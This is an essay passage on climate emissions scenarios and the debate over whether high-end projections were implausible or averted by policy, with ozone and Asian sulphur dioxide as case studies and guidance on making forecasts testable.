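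The filter is useful for removing scenarios that have already proved wrong, but its median depends on the outlook chosen. The median is 2.1°C with the IEA's Stated Policies outlook, in which emissions fall by about 1% a year, and 2.7°C with its Current Policies outlook, in which they stay near today's level. That difference is larger than the one between Medium and High.

The median also partly reflects what researchers chose to study, because the scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures. Researchers wrote most of them to study climate policy, so emissions often fall steeply after 2050, a period the filter does not cover.

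### Severe warming from lower emissions

Lower emissions don't rule out severe warming, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. In Hausfather's calculations, warming in the High scenario has a 5–95% range of 2.6 to 4.4°C in 2100. Even the Medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by then. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the IAMC, the consortium of researchers who build the energy models, also warns that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 in the highest new scenario.

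The climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, uses this uncertainty to defend SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor, RCP8.5. The Trump administration has proposed removing most references to both scenarios from the latest National Climate Assessment. Dessler accepts that their emissions may be implausible but argues that their temperatures are still plausible. He ran FaIR with 841 combinations of settings, all consistent with the warming observed so far. In 0.5% of them, SSP2-4.5, which has much lower emissions, produced more warming than SSP5-8.5 did in the median run.

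About four of the 841 runs reached that much warming, so it is possible but very unlikely with those emissions. The case is still worth studying, because planners of dams and sea walls consider risks of one in 200. Dessler also counted 98 passages in which the assessment describes the two scenarios. Ninety call them very high or high and none call them business as usual, so the complaint about mislabelling doesn't apply to the assessment.

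SSP5-8.5 is still an imperfect substitute for a sensitive climate. It reaches a given temperature with far more CO2 in the air than a sensitive climate would, and the extra CO2 makes the oceans more acidic and affects how plants grow. Dessler agrees that researchers could run sensitive models with lower emissions, but says few studies have done so.

The sharpest dispute is about warming after 2100. Hausfather extends the High scenario to 2150 and finds about a 60% chance of exceeding 4°C by then, compared with about 25% for the Medium scenario. In September 2026, he and the journalist David Wallace-Wells used such figures in a *New York Times* article to argue that the warming once called a worst case was still possible.

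In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) calls this a way of bringing RCP8.5 back. By 2150, the extended version of High has nearly the same cumulative emissions as RCP8.5 has by 2100. The designers used energy-system models to calculate emissions up to 2100 and simple rules after that, because they thought the models would be of little use so far ahead. Pielke also objects to the article calling the results "forecasts".

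Pielke is right about the word, since these are projections and the part after 2100 has particularly weak support. But the added warming can be estimated without an energy model. At about 0.1°C for every 180 billion tonnes of CO2, fifty more years of emissions at High's 2100 level would add roughly 1.5°C. Medium's extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes, which would add 0.7°C. Warming would stop at its 2100 level only if net emissions had fallen to about zero by then, which is also an assumption.

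### Emissions in 2026

Less than three months after the final scenario data became public, emissions in 2026 already seemed to be higher than in every main new scenario, including High. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, noticed this on a chart from the latest Global Carbon Budget and called the margins "razor thin".

The observation is awkward for a scenario meant to be as high as plausible, but it is almost no evidence about the rest of the century. The modellers matched emissions to the record for 2023 and stayed close to recent trends for 2024 and 2025. The storylines separate only from 2026, and Van Vuuren and colleagues expected the differences to stay small until 2030. At their average rates of change, High and Medium would move apart by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year.

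Other changes in the data are at least as large. The recent upward revision of past fossil CO2 figures, by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, could lift the record above scenarios matched to older data. El Niño helped raise land-use emissions by about 0.7 billion tonnes in 2026, and long-range scenarios don't predict the weather of a particular year. Fossil emissions, which matter more for the long-term trend, fell slightly that year.

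The fall is no better evidence for the low scenarios. Glen Peters, quoted by the Global Carbon Project, says a one-year drop "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change". The same caution applies to a one-year rise.

A few years of data can, however, rule out a scenario that requires immediate, steep cuts. To reach net zero by 2050, total emissions would have to fall by an average of about 1.7 billion tonnes a year from 2025. After three years without a decline, they would be more than 5 billion tonnes above that path, a gap too large to be explained by data revisions or El Niño. This is roughly what happened to SSP1-1.9, the lowest of the old scenarios, in which emissions began falling rapidly in 2020. By contrast, High and Medium would take about ten years to move 3 billion tonnes apart.

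## Telling a wrong forecast from a warning that was heeded

If CO2 emissions never come near the level in RCP8.5, either the scenario was unrealistic or people acted in time to avoid it. The emissions record can't settle which, because emissions end up below the projection in both cases. Four questions help:

- **What did the projection assume about policy?** If it already included the policies that followed, they can't explain why it was too high.
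- **Did policy then change?** A promise or a weakly enforced law doesn't count for much.
- **Did the change come before the turn in the data?** American mercury use and the lead in Greenland ice were already falling when *The Limits to Growth* appeared, so the book can't take credit for starting either decline.
- **Did comparable places without the policy turn too?** If they did, something else was probably responsible.

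The answers show whether policy changed the outcome, but not whether the warning caused the policy. The best evidence for that comes from the records of the people who made the decision.

### Ozone-depleting gases

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Production of the two main CFCs had been growing by more than 10% a year, but the growth stopped almost at once. Many consumers gave up spray cans, the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and recessions also reduced demand.

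The companies that reported their output made roughly 810,000 tonnes of the two gases in 1974 and 600,000 in 1982. Other uses then raised production by 6% a year, back to about 810,000 tonnes in 1987. That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Later amendments turned its limits into a ban, and production collapsed within a decade.

The evidence that this warning was heeded is about as good as such evidence gets, even though every country eventually joined the treaty, leaving none outside it for comparison. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, and use in developing countries kept rising into the mid-1990s while it fell in rich ones. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose again after 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities cracked down.

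The damage the treaty prevented is harder to estimate. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated these gases and production grew by 3% a year. In the model, where chemistry, winds and temperature affect one another, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses through the same kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. The real ozone layer is only a few per cent thinner than it was before 1980.

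Growth of 3% a year is slow compared with growth before 1974, or even the 6% of 1982–1987, but over 91 years it multiplies yearly production by 15. The stock formula for a pollutant with a 100-year lifetime gives a rough idea of how much the growth rate matters.

| Yearly production from 1974 | Stock in 2020 | Stock in 2065 | Reaches the 3% path's 2020 level in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3% | 11 | 46 | 2020 |
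| Grows by 2% | 8.4 | 24 | 2030 |
| Rises linearly, by 3% of the 1974 amount | 8.7 | 20 | 2030 |
| Grows by 1% | 6.6 | 13 | 2050 |
| Stays constant | 5.2 | 7.9 | 2170s |

*Stock in multiples of its 1974 level, assuming that it then equalled eight years of production and that all production escapes at once.*

The 2065 stock is nearly six times as large with 3% growth as with constant production, so the 67% figure depends heavily on the assumed rate. Ozone loss isn't proportional to the stock, so the table can't be converted directly into percentages of ozone. The 17% figure for 2020 is less sensitive to the assumed rate. With 1% growth, the stock reaches the same level thirty years later.

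The table also shows that the case for the treaty doesn't depend on exponential growth. Even if production had stayed at its 1974 level, the stock would have grown about fivefold by 2020. Instead, the total amount of ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine peaked in the 1990s and has been falling since.

A stronger objection to the 67% is that people in the simulation keep increasing production for decades after the damage becomes severe. Real governments would probably have acted eventually, even if they had ignored the first warning. The simulation therefore measures the treaty's effect compared with no response ever, which is larger than its effect compared with a late response.

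### Sulphur dioxide in Asia

In the next case, researchers published both the projection and its assumptions beforehand. *RAINS-ASIA* (Downing, Ramankutty and Shah, 1997) describes a computer model of acid rain funded by the World Bank and other donors. In its base case, energy demand in Asia grows by 4% a year, coal keeps its share of about 41%, and governments add no new pollution controls. Sulphur dioxide emissions then rise from 34 million tonnes in 1990 to 110 million in 2020.

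The projection soon looked too high. Carmichael, Streets and colleagues reported in *Changing Trends in Sulfur Emissions in Asia* (2002) that Asian emissions had fallen from 38.5 million tonnes in 1995 to 34.4 million in 2000. The base case had projected 53 million for 2000. Nearly all of the fall was in China, which emitted 20.8 million tonnes in 2000 instead of the projected 34.3 million. They lowered the projection for Asia in 2020 to 40–45 million tonnes.

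That first decline is weak evidence of a heeded warning. Carmichael and colleagues attribute it partly to an economic slowdown and falling industrial coal use, along with the closure of small, inefficient plants and some high-sulphur mines. China's main new programme, which set stricter rules for the worst-affected areas, began in January 1998, when emissions were already falling. Carmichael and colleagues wondered whether the decline would survive an economic recovery, but emissions rose quickly after 2000 and passed their old peak.

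The second decline is much more convincing. In 2006 the Chinese government set a binding target to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% in five years. The share of coal-fired generating capacity with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, rose from about an eighth in 2005 to more than four fifths in 2010. Official figures show emissions peaking at 25.9 million tonnes in 2006 and falling to 3.2 million in 2020. The government changed how it calculated emissions in between, and independent estimates are higher, but they also show a fall of more than two thirds. Coal use kept growing until 2013, so a weak economy can't explain why emissions started to fall.

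Because Downing and colleagues published their assumptions, it is possible to separate an error in the drivers from the effect of pollution controls:

projection − actual = (projection − rerun) + (rerun − actual)

The rerun is the old calculation with the recorded driver and no new controls. China burned about 3.8 times as much coal in 2020 as in 1990. If sulphur emissions had grown in proportion, they would have risen from 21.9 million tonnes to about 84 million. The base case had 60.7 million. With a cautious 10 million tonnes as the actual figure, the sum is

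61 − 10 = (61 − 84) + (84 − 10), or 51 = −23 + 74

The projection was about 51 million tonnes too high, even though coal use grew faster than expected, which should have made it 23 million too low. Cleaner coal and cleaner plants account for the combined difference of 74 million. Policy was not responsible for all of that, since some old plants would have closed anyway. But slower growth than expected, the usual reason for dismissing a failed forecast of doom, does not explain this error. Downing and colleagues suggested using the base case as a worst case because it contained no new controls, and China's coal use then grew by more than enough to exceed it.

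India, the obvious comparison, set sulphur limits for power stations in 2015, postponed them repeatedly and exempted most plants in 2025. A 2017 satellite study by Can Li and colleagues found that sulphur emissions had fallen by 75% in China since 2007 and risen by half in India. The comparison is imperfect because India's soils are less sensitive to acid rain and the problem got less attention there. India also shows that the projection had ordinary errors. The base case put Indian emissions at 18.5 million tonnes in 2020, but they were roughly 10 million, even though few controls were in place.

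The forecast's own role in China is less clear. By 1997, a survey by China's environmental agency had found acid rain affecting about 40% of the country's farmland, and city residents could see and smell the pollution, so officials had reasons to act even without a projection to 2020.

### Carbon dioxide and the choice of baseline

Most of the harm projected from CO2 is still in the future, so people argue about how much expected warming has fallen. In May 2026, Hausfather and colleagues credited policy and technology with a 0.7°C reduction in the warming projected for 2100. That is the difference between about 3.5°C in the average baseline in the IPCC's latest collection and 2.8°C in an early version of the Medium scenario. Starting from RCP8.5 would have given a reduction of 1.7°C.

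| Starting point | Warming in 2100 | Reduction to 2.8°C |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | about 4.5°C | 1.7°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2015 | 3.6°C | 0.8°C |
| Average baseline | about 3.5°C | 0.7°C |
| Baselines with emissions as low as RCP4.5 | about 2.8°C | about 0 |

Every row has the same present policies and emissions, and only the imagined past differs. Someone can therefore pick the top row to show that climate policy has worked or the bottom one to show that it has done nothing. Hausfather and colleagues call the true baseline "inherently unknowable" and defend the average only as more justifiable than the extreme.

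The difference also depends on the end point. The final version of Medium, released in September, reaches 2.9°C, which lowers the difference from 0.7°C to about 0.6°C. The agreement from the 2025 COP30 climate conference uses a higher starting point and a lower end point. Pielke (2025) points out in *The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past* that the agreement credits "collective progress" with moving the world from more than 4°C "according to some projections" to 2.3–2.5°C. The first figure comes from the high end of the old projections, and the second assumes that countries fully carry out their latest pledges.

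Critics say the worst case was never likely, so nobody averted it. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke compares those who credit climate policy to a parent whose son grows from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16. At that rate, he would be nine feet tall at 28. The parent consults a doctor, feeds the boy well and takes the credit when he stops growing at 6 feet 2 inches.

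Pielke thinks a scenario has to be plausible on the evidence available when researchers write it, whatever happens later. RCP8.5 failed that test because its coal use was unrealistic and because it needed solar panels to improve more slowly than before. The fall in solar costs since 2011 continued a trend of about fifty years, so Pielke thinks the baseline should have included it from the start.

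This is a good argument against the 1.7°C. It is weaker against the 0.7°C, which already leaves out the extreme case, although Pielke adds that the other scenarios of that generation also relied on a return to coal. If so, the average baseline is too high and 0.7°C is an overestimate. Hausfather and colleagues mention a bias in the other direction. Many of the baselines in the collection date from after 2011 and include some of the later fall in clean-energy costs, so the average is too low to represent what people expected in 2011. Nobody has shown which bias is larger.

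The solar trend is also partly a result of policy. American government research in the 1970s helped make solar panels a commercial product, German and Japanese subsidies expanded the market, and Chinese investment brought prices down further. Extending the cost trend in a baseline therefore ignores policy's role in producing it, while holding costs fixed attributes the whole decline to policy, including the part due to what companies would have invented anyway.

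Pielke goes too far in concluding that if the scenarios were flawed from the beginning, climate policy has "accomplished very little". A bad baseline invalidates the usual estimate of the policy's benefit, but the actual benefit could still be large. In the growth analogy, we can't tell from the nine-foot projection whether the doctor's advice added an inch.

The timing is mixed evidence that warnings were heeded. Growth in fossil CO2 emissions slowed from about 3% a year in the 2000s to 0.8% a year in the decade to 2024, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025). Coal's share of the world's energy began to fall around 2013, before the Paris Agreement of 2015, so the agreement can't have started that decline. Earlier policies could have contributed, including solar subsidies and China's 2013 plan to reduce air pollution, which limited coal use to protect people's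 health.

Comparing countries doesn't show whether a forecast was wrong or a warning was heeded, either. Emissions in the developed countries of the OECD peaked around 2005, but in the United States, which is one of them, cheap gas replaced much of the coal without a national carbon price. The Global Carbon Project lists the switch from coal to gas as one cause of the global slowdown, along with climate policies, technology and renewables. No country is really free of the effects of climate policy, because a government that has never subsidized solar power can still import panels that other governments' subsidies made cheap.

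Some analysts compare the record with a continuation of the earlier trend, which avoids the question of what would have happened without policy. Hausfather (2026), in *Plateauing CO2 emissions have slowed atmospheric growth*, does this for the concentration of CO2 in the air. About 78% of the increase avoided relative to that trend comes from slower growth in fossil emissions, and 22% from lower land-use emissions. The comparison is a fair measure of how much has changed since the old trend ended, but it can't show why the trend ended. If the trend was about to slow even without policy, part of the "avoided" CO2 would never have been added to the air.

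### Why a forecaster can always claim to have been heeded

A forecaster who warns of a disaster is right if it happens and can say that people listened if it doesn't. When it doesn't, a critic can just as safely say that it was never going to happen, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning.

Once a policy is in force, a good outcome is weak evidence about whether the forecast behind it was right. Outcomes in comparable places without the policy are much stronger evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of serious harm at 80% without a policy and 10% with it, while a sceptic puts it at 5% either way. The government adopts the policy and no harm follows. The forecaster gave this outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 95%, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now put the chance that the forecaster is right at 49%. If a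 similar country does nothing and also escapes harm, that chance should fall to 17%, because the forecaster gave this second outcome only a 20% chance and the sceptic again gave it 95%.

A forecaster can make the claim testable by recording several things in advance:

- the policies in the projection, with a cut-off date
- yearly figures for each driver, and the full method, so that others can rerun it with the recorded values
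- separate projections with and without the proposed policy, and a probability for each range
- something measurable that would change if the policy worked but not if growth merely slowed, such as sulphur released per tonne of coal
- the places that will serve as comparisons
- a date and a level at which the projection without the policy counts as wrong

Downing and colleagues did much of this in 1997. They gave figures for each country and decade, and published scenarios for 2020 with emissions of 63, 50 or 16 million tonnes, depending on how strictly governments controlled them. But they did not give probabilities or say what result would have counted against the model.

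To use invented numbers, a forecaster might say today that India's sulphur dioxide emissions will exceed 12 million tonnes in 2035 if coal use grows by at least 2% a year and fewer than a quarter of coal plants run scrubbers. The forecaster might add that emissions will be below 8 million tonnes if more than three quarters of the plants run them. In 2035 anyone could look up coal use and the share of plants with scrubbers to see which forecast applied. If coal use had grown by at least 2% a year, fewer than a quarter of plants ran scrubbers and emissions were only 9 million tonnes, the first forecast would be wrong, and the forecaster could not claim that the warning had been heeded.
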